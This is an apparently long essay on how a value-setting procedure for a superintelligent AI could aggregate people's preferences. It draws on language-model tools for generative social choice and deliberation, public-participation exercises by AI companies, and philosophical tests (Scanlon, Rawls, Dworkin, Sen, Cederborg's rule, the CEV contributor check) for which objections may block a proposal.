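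People may carry out threats, even though doing so usually hurts them, because they can misjudge each other and because some targets will refuse to give in on principle. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the value of a future in which many groups bargain, because on many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Some terrible things may also take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent elsewhere does good, the harm slightly outweighs the good.

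This conclusion depends on how good and bad add up. If there is a limit to how good the future can be, and bad things subtract from good ones without counting for more, a future in which a few threats are carried out could still be close to the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely.

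Extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. A procedure that calculates the bargain for people has an advantage because it can ignore any commitment made to improve someone's bargaining position. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail in the moral parliament for similar reasons, though he had no full definition of it.

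Such a ban would require the procedure to tell a threat from a sincere wish. Alice doesn't care about animals and would mistreat them only to get something from Bob, so a procedure that knew her preferences could disregard her threat. Cederborg's fanatics want to hurt people and would try to even if nobody offered them anything, so a ban on threats would not affect them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the most destructive threats, or that it would last, since people who expect to gain from making threats have a reason to oppose it.

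## Writing proposals that many can accept

The Nash formula and the moral parliament could choose option D, which divides the galaxies among all three uses, only because someone had proposed it. Bargainers routinely invent such options when neither side will accept the other's favourite, but a voting rule only ranks the options on its list. When the list contained only new minds (A), human culture (B) and wild galaxies (C), the hundred people's preferences formed a majority cycle. Adding D ended the cycle because D beats each of the others.

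Real ballots also leave out compromises. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered British voters the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Nobody could vote for an arrangement in between, though one might have had far more support.

But adding options can bring the cycle back. Suppose option E takes most of the wild galaxies in D and gives them to the other two uses. Groups 1 and 2 value E at 0.8 and group 3 values it at 0.2, so E beats D by 80 to 20. Option F, worth 0.3 to group 1, 0.85 to group 2 and 0.6 to group 3, then beats E by 55 to 45, and D beats F by 65 to 35. When people are dividing something, some majority can usually gain by taking from everyone else. A search for good proposals therefore needs a better goal than finding one that a majority prefers to the last.

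### A set of statements in proportion

Fish and colleagues use a language model for two tasks. From what a person has written, it predicts how highly that person would rate any statement. It also drafts new statements that a given group should like. The result is a slate, a short list of statements that represents the population in proportion. If 100 people are to have a slate of five, each statement should represent 20 of them. The process has three steps:

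1. Find the statement that does best among some 20 people, judged by the lowest rating any of those 20 would give it.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to those 20 people.
3. Set them aside and repeat with everyone else until the slate is full.

In the galaxies example, suppose the only possible statements are the original four options. Twenty members of group 1 give A the top rating, so A goes on the slate, and another 20 add it again. Twenty members of group 2 add B, and group 3 adds C. This leaves five people from group 1 and 15 from group 2. The lowest rating among these 20 people is 0 for A and C, 0.5 for B and 0.7 for D, so D fills the last place on the slate.

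If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the slate has a property called balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate some statement 0.7 or higher, then at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate 0.7 or higher. The same holds for every other rating. The process therefore can't completely ignore a group large enough to deserve a statement. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, even ones nobody has thought of. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), no other method of this kind had a proven guarantee of representation at the time.

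A slate of five conflicting statements describes a disagreement without settling it. A procedure could produce a single answer by limiting the slate to one statement. The process would then choose D, which has the highest minimum rating among all hundred people. But the guarantee would protect only a group that included everybody, and a single person who gave every draft the lowest rating would make all drafts tie. The method also assumes that one person's 0.7 means about the same as another's, an interpersonal comparison that voting rules avoid.

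Fish and colleagues tested the process on the topic of abortion in August 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it correctly ordered about 87% of pairs of differing ratings. One hundred Americans described their views, from which the process produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against abortion, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 of these people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest ratings, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, the figure was 78, so the more elaborate process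 improved the result only modestly.

A model can't read the views of billions of people at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can read the views of even slightly fewer people at a time than one statement should represent, no process can keep the guarantee in every case. The cases where it fails are contrived, with huge numbers of statements that each appeal to a different small group. If people's preferences follow some pattern, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

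*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel, calculates how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, a group that deserves a statement may end up with statements two points worse than one it could have had. If the drafts attract only 80% of the supporters that the best possible drafts would, a group has to be 25% larger for the guarantee to cover it. No method can do much better with a model that makes such errors.

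The sequel also limits the total length of the slate. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the method gives the nine people nine tenths of the words. Boehmer and colleagues tried it on reviews of medicines and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The method's slates scored up to 40% higher than those from simpler methods, but the scores came from GPT-4o, using a separate set of prompts, and not from the people the slates were meant to represent. The model also drafted worse statements when it had to please many people with diverse opinions. Boehmer and colleagues intend the method to inform political decisions at most.

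### The Habermas machine

In an earlier experiment, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) looked for one statement that a whole group could endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports their test of a system called the Habermas machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

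In groups of about five, participants each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election, with a voting rule that prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting the vote. Participants ranked a few of the resulting statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, which participants also ranked. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

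To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator, who could earn a bonus by writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts. When the machine revised its draft in response to criticism, participants preferred the revision to the original about two thirds of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, attributes the strong endorsements mainly to the simulated election. An earlier version of the system added up predicted ratings instead. That method depends on comparing how strongly people feel and rewards those who exaggerate.

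The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of members, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own opinions more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. A statement can therefore give a minority more than its share of weight even as discussion shrinks that minority.

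Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, but did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit did not change, and the disputes that matter most to a value-setting procedure are probably more like the one over Brexit.

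Critics have questioned both the result and the aim. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it objective. Participants knew that an algorithm was writing the group statements, so this could explain part of their support. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around reaching consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for.

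Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. That is a good reply for a discussion forum, but a procedure that has to decide what to do can't act on an account of a disagreement.

### Who controls the list

Whoever writes the proposals has power over the outcome even if everyone else votes freely, which economists call agenda control. Suppose the drafter belongs to group 1 and has the sole right to make one proposal, and the galaxies stay wild if it fails. The drafter proposes E rather than D, because E is worth 0.8 to group 1 instead of 0.7 and still beats wild galaxies by 80 votes to 20. Group 3 then gets 0.2 instead of the 0.7 it would get from D. The drafter could take even more, because group 2 will vote for anything it values above 0.6.

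Shareholder votes fit this pattern. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), a paper on organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, cites studies in which company management's proposals nearly always passed and management won suspiciously many of the close votes. Managers may also avoid proposing what they expect to lose, so the high pass rate alone doesn't prove that they override shareholders' wishes.

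A language model that drafts proposals has the same power, as do the people who train it and write its instructions. If it never drafts a certain kind of compromise, even accurate predictions of people's votes won't show that they would have liked it. The model is also likely to overestimate support for the draft with the highest predicted support, and this error can grow as it considers more drafts. Showing the leading drafts to a fresh sample of people, as Fish and colleagues did, can correct for this.

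*Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure in which everyone chooses between making a proposal and voting. If more than two people want to propose, a lottery picks two of them, and the rest of the group votes on their proposals. In a small group, giving up one's vote for the chance to propose is a real sacrifice. Among billions of people, a single vote has almost no effect, so nearly everyone might choose to propose, and the lottery would pick two drafts written by amateurs. The paper also studies only options that can be arranged along a single line, and the possible uses of the galaxies can't be arranged that way.

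Fish and colleagues suggest checking the drafter by having participants vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's slate. The group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a large group that the slate had left out. This works for a slate of several statements. For a single outcome, the check is too weak if rejecting a draft requires everyone's agreement, and too strict if any majority can reject it, because some majority would prefer a different division to D. A procedure that lets everyone propose still needs a rule for when to stop.

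### Vague wording

A system that searches for broad support may favor vague proposals, because they can be the easiest to agree on. All hundred people might endorse "use the galaxies with respect for life, culture and nature" and still disagree about how to use each galaxy. *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, therefore scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Its example of a popular but poor statement is "the wage should be fair".

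Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness really wins support. They measure how ambiguous a rule is by asking many people, or a language model playing many people, whether the rule permits each of a set of cases. If x is the average share of "yes" answers for a case, the disagreement about it is

4x(1 − x).

The score for each case is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer, 0.36 when 90% say yes, and 1 when answers are evenly split. The rule's score is the average over all cases.

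Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to be better at bringing opponents together, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over people who disagreed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scores came from simulated people, which the researchers had compared with real people on only one topic. The study also doesn't show what would happen if a machine tried thousands of wordings and kept the most popular.

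Some vagueness is useful in a text that must last, because its drafters can't foresee every case. But it leaves the decision to whoever interprets the text. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different AI systems applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues warn that vague principles fail in new situations and that political slogans can take over systems that rely on free text. A procedure could reduce both risks by having people approve a set of decided cases along with the text. For the galaxies, one case might settle whether the rule allows new minds in a galaxy that contains only rock and gas.

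Even when a text is precise, people can endorse its words without accepting their consequences. After deliberating with the Habermas machine, participants still said in a third of rounds that their original opinion expressed their view better than the group's statement did. They had spent 15 minutes on the question, and the result had no consequences for them.

People can take much longer to agree when the consequences are real. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how American patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years and many rounds of consultation to settle on a formula for allocating donated kidneys, which weighs ten factors. They could also learn from patients already on the waiting list how the old rules treated them. Nobody can report back from the distant future of the galaxies, so people asked to approve a plan for that future would have to rely on predictions.

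### How much the public has decided

In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for an AI system and evaluate one another's proposals, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded the principles, and used them to train a research model. Anthropic also used one clause to train a model that it released. The company had not fixed in advance how it would merge, change or reject proposals, so it kept the final say over disagreements.

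OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in such decisions. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that their projects shared assumptions the teams seldom stated. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules.

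Later that year, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the document and that the company changed it in response to some disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, puts agreement at 80%, says participants came from more than 50 countries, and mentions new guidance on political content. Because OpenAI had already written the text that the survey started from, it had the same advantage as the drafter in the galaxies example.

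Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation has handed over in a given area.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | A company writes its own rules |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the organisation interprets as it likes | Collective Constitutional AI |
| 2 | Writes complete rules, which the organisation can change or veto only in ways fixed beforehand | An AI company adopts the public's rules unless it uses a veto it defined in advance |
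| 3 | Makes binding decisions | An AI company must adopt the public's rules if they are feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | A system of checks and balances controls its own rules |

By these definitions OpenAI's survey also belongs at level 1, since the company chose which changes to make. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a mechanism for public feedback. The levels measure only how much power an organisation transfers. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about posts on the company's platforms, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. They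 warn that moving up the scale with a poor process can commit an organisation to a bad decision.

The public can also have a high level of control in one area while most of the power lies elsewhere. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective decisions come up throughout the development of an AI system, and that the public has meaningful control only if it has a say in all of them. For example, people could write every rule in a model's instructions while the company alone decided what data to train it on and how to test whether it followed the rules.

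A value-setting procedure whose result nobody could veto would have to work at level 3 or above. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI show that companies can collect proposals and objections from about a thousand people and use some of them. These exercises offer little evidence about how people would answer if their answers were binding, or whether those who disliked the result would accept it.

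## Which objections can stop a proposal

Some people will reject any proposal, however carefully it is drafted. A dissenter may have found a real injustice, or may object only because the proposal lets other people live in peace. A procedure that lets any objection stop a proposal may never produce a result, but if no objection can stop one, people have no protection beyond the aggregation rule that overruled them. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore suggested tests to decide which objections count.

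### A veto for everyone

One answer is to count every objection. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, says he thinks anyone planning to use powerful AI on a large scale has an ethical duty to come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. He adds that this would let engineers and governments work together without hiding their goals. He suggested finding such a plan with the Nash formula and the random-dictator baseline, and Cederborg objected that this baseline lets a few fanatics dominate everyone else. Davidad replied that the randomly drawn person could only choose among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, so nobody could choose hell for other people, who would be better off without the AI.

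If a proposal had to leave no one worse off by their own standards, everyone would have a veto, and Cederborg argues that no option would survive. Suppose Gregg believes that anything as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, and no gift would change his mind. Dave is a heretic and doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than without it. If it leaves him alone, Gregg considers the world worse than it would be without the AI. So no action is a Pareto improvement, and two such people among billions are enough to rule out every option. Because Gregg's objection is sincere and not a bargaining tactic, even a computer that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would find no permitted action.

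One reply is that most hostile people would accept a proposal if they were compensated enough. Suppose ten people have a cake each and a machine can make 20 more. Nine of them care only about their own cake. The tenth is a fanatic who dislikes others gaining a cake as much as he likes gaining one himself. If the nine get one extra cake each and he gets eleven, he comes out ahead by 11 − 9 = 2, so everyone gains. Deals that benefit everyone exist whenever the gains outweigh people's wish to see others do badly. But the fanatic gets more than half the new cakes because he is spiteful, and the reply doesn't work for Gregg, who would not accept any compensation.

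Gregg might change his mind on reflection. Heretics already go unpunished, so he might come to see an AI that leaves them alone as no worse than the present. Cederborg doubts this. Many people think that one terrible act makes a person unethical whatever else they do, just as one murder makes someone a murderer for life. Gregg's conviction is similarly simple, so reflection has little to correct. Reflection would also have to change the minds of everyone who shares his view. If one person in a million shared it and reflection persuaded 99.9% of them, about eight people worldwide would still hold it.

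A third reply changes the baseline to a world where the AI exists but never does anything. Gregg could no longer object to its existence. But someone else might think that an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, and becomes an unethical ruler only when it does something other than punish heretics. That person would still veto every action. This view is more unusual than Gregg's, so the new baseline helps, but it doesn't guarantee that any option remains.

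Ignoring hostile objections would not guarantee it either. Cederborg imagines two admirers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once took the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed too. The same stones can't form both temples, but Intef thinks that anyone with the power to rebuild the older one must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Neither wants to harm anyone, but each would prefer no AI to one that fails in this duty.

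These characters are contrived, but a universal veto works only if no such pair exists among 8.2 billion people, which is very hard to believe. Davidad's original wording, "as close as possible", avoids the empty set, but the procedure then has to measure how close each option comes, which means weighing Gregg's loss against Dave's. A veto was attractive because it seemed to make such interpersonal comparisons unnecessary.

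### Doing nothing also needs consent

The universal veto has a deeper problem, which would remain even if everyone were reasonable. Unanimity protects people from group decisions that would harm them, but not from harm that no group decided on. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock describe a factory whose chimney soils a neighbour's laundry, and compare this cost to a tax the neighbour never agreed to pay.

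When a change needs everyone's consent, the default that applies until they agree determines who can block it. If a factory may smoke until everyone agrees to stop it, its owner can veto a ban. If smoke is illegal until everyone agrees to allow it, a neighbour can veto the smoke. Either default is imposed on someone who never accepted it. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) argues that Buchanan and Tullock need the second default. To give everyone a veto over an act, a community must first forbid the act, so a veto over everything means that nobody may do anything without permission. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay starts from the opposite default, under which people may do as they like and then make agreements about the side effects.

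The political scientist Douglas Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, because a government's inaction is also a choice of policy. If two people disagree about whether to change a policy, one of them will have to live under a policy they reject. A rule that requires everyone's consent for change protects only the people who prefer the current policy. In Rae's example, such a rule lets a man keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child goes hungry.

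Leaving the galaxies wild, for example, would go against the wishes of 80 of the hundred people. A decision not to build a superintelligence could leave people to die of diseases it would have cured, without anyone having asked them. A universal veto therefore still imposes outcomes on people, and it gives one outcome, the baseline, a special status.

Rae also thinks that any retreat from full consent, even to agreement by everyone but one, is no different in kind from majority rule or dictatorship. This is right in the narrow sense that each overrules somebody. But a person is much less likely to be among 82,000 people whom a procedure may overrule than among four billion, and most people would care about the difference.

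A defender of the veto could argue that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Many people believe this, and it could justify favouring inaction. But some people reject this moral principle, so a defender who uses it can no longer rely on consent alone.

### Reasons that others could accept

If a procedure can't satisfy every objection, it could consider the reasons behind them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known test of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) puts it, an action is permissible if we can justify it to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. People who can't negotiate can imagine each person's position and ask whether anyone in it would have a good enough reason to reject the principles.

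A reason for rejecting a principle has to be personal, individual and generic. It is personal if it concerns what the principle would do to someone's own life. It is individual if it belongs to one person, so people can't pool many small complaints into a large one. It is generic if anybody in the same position would have it, whatever their name or tastes.

In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. He is receiving painful electric shocks, and his rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, enough viewers will outweigh Jones. Under Scanlon's test, each viewer has to compare their complaint with his, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious. The test also protects a minority from being outweighed by billions of tiny gains.

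The test also covers complaints about inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which measures bias towards inaction, includes an instruction for applying Scanlon's view. The instruction is to consider the people who would be burdened by the action together with those who would be burdened by inaction. The test gives no special status to doing nothing, so it avoids Rae's objection.

In a simplified version of the idea, which a computer might apply to the galaxies, each person's complaint against an option is how much less utility it gives them than the best option available to them. The procedure picks the option whose largest complaint is smallest.

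| Option | Group 1's complaint | Group 2's complaint | Group 3's complaint | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new happy minds | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B: human culture | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: left wild | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| D: all three uses | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Option D wins easily. But comparing complaints requires a common scale, just as adding utilities does. If we multiply group 3's utilities by four, its complaint against D becomes 1.2, and C wins instead. The ban on pooling complaints can also give one person too much power. If one person would lose 1 unit from a proposal and 8.2 billion people would each lose 0.9 without it, that person's complaint is the largest and stops the proposal.

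Scanlon's theory is also hard to apply to the galaxies, because nobody will ever visit them. Someone who wants them left wild for their own sake has no personal reason, in Scanlon's sense, to object. Scanlon limits his theory to what people owe one another, so it could rule out a plan that treats people badly but may not help much in choosing between happy minds and untouched nature.

Critics object most often to the word "reasonably". Gregg rejects a principle of tolerance, and Scanlon's followers would call this unreasonable because Gregg's convictions don't entitle him to control Dave's life. But that is a judgement about how much weight each person's claim deserves. We have to make it before we know who is being reasonable, and once we have made it, imagining an agreement seems to add nothing. Scanlon could answer that the test still constrains the judgement, since it requires a comparison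 between individuals and excludes sums and appeals to impersonal values. This is a good answer for a person thinking about what to do. In a value-setting procedure, however, the designers have to build the judgement into a machine, and in doing so they decide whose objections can stop a proposal.

John Rawls applied a related idea to political power in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that on basic political questions, citizens should justify their use of state power by "public reasons", which they can expect other reasonable citizens to accept. A law based only on one religion's scripture would fail this test, even if most citizens believed in the scripture. For Rawls, reasonable citizens offer fair terms and keep to them if others do. They also accept that sincere, well-informed people may still disagree about religion and morality.

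This standard favours option D, since people with different values can defend a fair division to one another. "Happiness is the only thing that matters" is not a public reason for A. Still, Rawls thought that our relation to the natural world was usually not a basic question of justice, so citizens could vote on it according to their own values. But he had in mind ordinary laws, which a later majority can repeal. If the vote about the galaxies leads to lock-in, the case for demanding public reasons is much stronger.

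Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), allowed people to accept the same rule for different reasons. Roughly, a rule qualifies if every member of the public, after enough reflection, prefers it to having no rule on the matter. This again gives every idealised person a veto, so the result again depends on the baseline, which here is having no rule. If having no rule means a random-dictator lottery, D is the only one of the four options that everyone prefers to the lottery. If it means wild galaxies, group 3 prefers having no rule to A, B and D.

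### Leaving some preferences out

A procedure could instead filter preferences before combining them, so that hostile wishes never become objections. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding utilities, excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, because he based utilitarian morality on goodwill among the members of a community. A malicious person remains a member, and his other preferences count in full.

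Harsanyi's filter depends on people's motives. It would remove the wishes of someone who enjoys Dave's pain, but it might not remove Gregg's wishes, because Gregg may feel no malice and simply believe he has a duty.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one has and does oneself, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. His example is a town that can build either a theatre or a swimming pool. To use invented numbers, suppose 40 people want to use the theatre, 35 want to swim, and 25 would use neither but think the theatre is immoral. The pool wins by 60 to 40, although more people would have used the theatre. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences gives some people more than an equal say, since the swimmers benefit from other people's opinions as well as their own. An election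 can't separate the two kinds of preference, so he wanted individual rights to protect people where external preferences were likely to decide the result.

Dworkin's distinction excludes Gregg's wish, whatever its motive. Applied strictly, it would also exclude much that a value-setting procedure is supposed to consider, such as the wish that future people flourish, which is an external preference. In the galaxies example, nobody will personally use the galaxies, so almost no preferences would count.

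Under Cederborg's narrower rule, stated in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI considers a preference about Steve only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same protection applies to everyone whose preferences the AI extrapolates. People's wishes about galaxies still count, because they are not about any particular person.

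The rule works well against Yudkowsky's 1% of fanatics, whose wish for hell made the random-dictator baseline worth −0.01 to the other 99%. If the AI ignores that wish, the worst a fanatic can do when drawn as dictator is leave the others with nothing. The baseline is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 to the others, and the fanatics can no longer demand the whole future.

An AI that follows the rule will sometimes refuse what nearly everybody wants. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes another Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Billions of people would like the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it, and they agree about everything else. An AI that follows the rule will leave Dave alone anyway. Cederborg concludes that the rule is incompatible with building an AI that simply does what a group wants, and regards this kind of protection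 as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The two conditions also leave gaps. An inquisitor who believes that burning a heretic will save his soul is concerned for the heretic's well-being, so his preference would count unless extrapolation corrected his beliefs. A wish to see a murderer suffer for what he did would not count, but a wish to protect his next victim would. Some wishes are hard to classify. Gregg could insist that he only cares what kind of AI governs the world, and that this is a preference about the AI. The rule also protects only the people whose preferences the AI extrapolates. If minds created later have no standing, anyone could create heretics in order to punish them.

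### The price of a personal sphere

Cederborg's rule gives each person special influence over matters that concern them. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even a small amount of such protection can conflict with the Pareto principle. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and either a prudish man reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

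| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read a book himself than let it corrupt Lewd, and Lewd would also rather Prude read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book if the other doesn't. Prude would choose not to read it, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Lewd would choose to read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and therefore above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle requires the opposite order, and the result is a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can respect unanimous preferences and give even two people one such protected choice each, if people may have any preferences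 at all.

A procedure that protects personal choices will let Lewd read the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. A procedure that follows unanimous preferences will give Prude a book he doesn't want to read. The conflict arises because each man has views about the other's reading. Ignoring those views removes the conflict, but it overrules a preference that both men share.

Another answer is to let them trade. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and each would be using his right instead of losing it. This works for two people and one book, if somebody can check that Prude reads it. In a population of billions, such trades face all the obstacles to individual bargaining. For a lasting decision, respecting personal choices seems safer, since losing a mutually preferred outcome is usually a smaller mistake than permanently giving others control over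 someone's life. But a procedure with protected spheres can't guarantee that every unanimous wish will be acted on.

### The sponsors' veto

Even with such protections, a procedure could produce something its builders find horrifying. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of humanity, after extrapolation, wants to own artificial people as slaves. The builders, who belong to the other 10%, strongly object, but the majority wants slaves so much that even a moral parliament would not stop them. The builders can't defend going ahead as fair to everyone, because it would be very unfair to the slaves.

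The builders could inspect the result and stop it themselves, but this would tempt them to reject anything they disliked. Arbital's ancient Greeks, for example, might have cancelled a good future because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore gives the decision to the contributors' extrapolated preferences, which may be better than their present ones:

1. The AI works out what everyone on Earth would want. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check, the AI removes that worry, so that the check can't influence the result in advance.
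2. It separately works out what the project's contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more. These extrapolated contributors can only accept or reject the first result. They can't amend it, and they must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they might get something better by rejecting it.
3. If they accept, the AI carries out the first result.
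4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not care about other people's wishes or welfare.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback under the same conditions, and if they accept it, the AI carries it out.
6. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely, and people think again or follow a plan agreed beforehand.

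The fallback depends on consistency, since people who would have ignored everyone else if they had the power can't easily complain when others leave out that part of them. Arbital defends the final shutdown on the grounds that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

The design limits what the sponsors can gain because, unlike the drafter who proposed E instead of D, they can't propose anything or use their veto to bargain. The worst they can do is waste an opportunity, if a shutdown leaves the world roughly as it was.

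But shutdown is not neutral, for the reason Rae gave. The contributors would still control the project and could decide what to try next, while people who needed the AI's help would go without it. Weighting votes by contribution also favours people with money, useful skills or early access. A rich funder might have more say than a billion people who have never heard of the project. The fallback removes uncaring parts of everyone's preferences, but Arbital describes no such filter for the contributors who vote, so a contributor can still veto a proposal for selfish reasons.

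Arbital's defence is strongest as a claim about what the sponsors may refuse to do. Someone who builds a machine and learns that it would create slaves surely has the right to turn it off. But anyone else who discovered this would have the same right, including the future slaves, so this right doesn't explain why only sponsors should vote. A fairer check might give the same yes-or-no vote to randomly chosen people from around the world. Adding many such checks would bring back the problem of the universal veto. If ten independent groups each had a 10% chance of rejecting an acceptable proposal, the proposal would pass all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

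### One intolerant group

Suppose five of the hundred people in the galaxies example belong to a sect that believes everyone must live by its law, and that anyone who could enforce it but lets others live differently commits a grave wrong. The procedure proposes option D, to be carried out by an AI that also protects everyone's freedom to live as they choose, and the sect would rather have no AI.

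| Test | Can the sect's objection stop the proposal? |
|---|---|
| Universal veto, with no AI as the baseline | Yes, unless the sect would accept something in return |
| Scanlon's reasonable rejection | No, because other people's lives give the sect no strong personal complaint |
| Rawls's public reason | No, because the sect offers no terms that others could accept |
| Gaus's version | Yes, unless enough reflection would change the sect's mind |
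| Harsanyi's exclusion of malice | Not by itself, but a sincere belief counts and goes into the sum |
| Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences | No, because the procedure doesn't count it |
| Cederborg's rule | No, unless the sect is trying to save other people's souls, in which case its wish counts and the aggregation rule decides |
| Contributor check | Only if the sect's members, or people who agree with them, dominate the contributors |

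The contributor check gives the least predictable result. If the sect had paid for most of the project, it could reject the tolerant future and trigger the fallback. The fallback would remove selfish preferences, but a missionary's concern for other people's souls isn't selfish, so the sect's wishes might still count there too.

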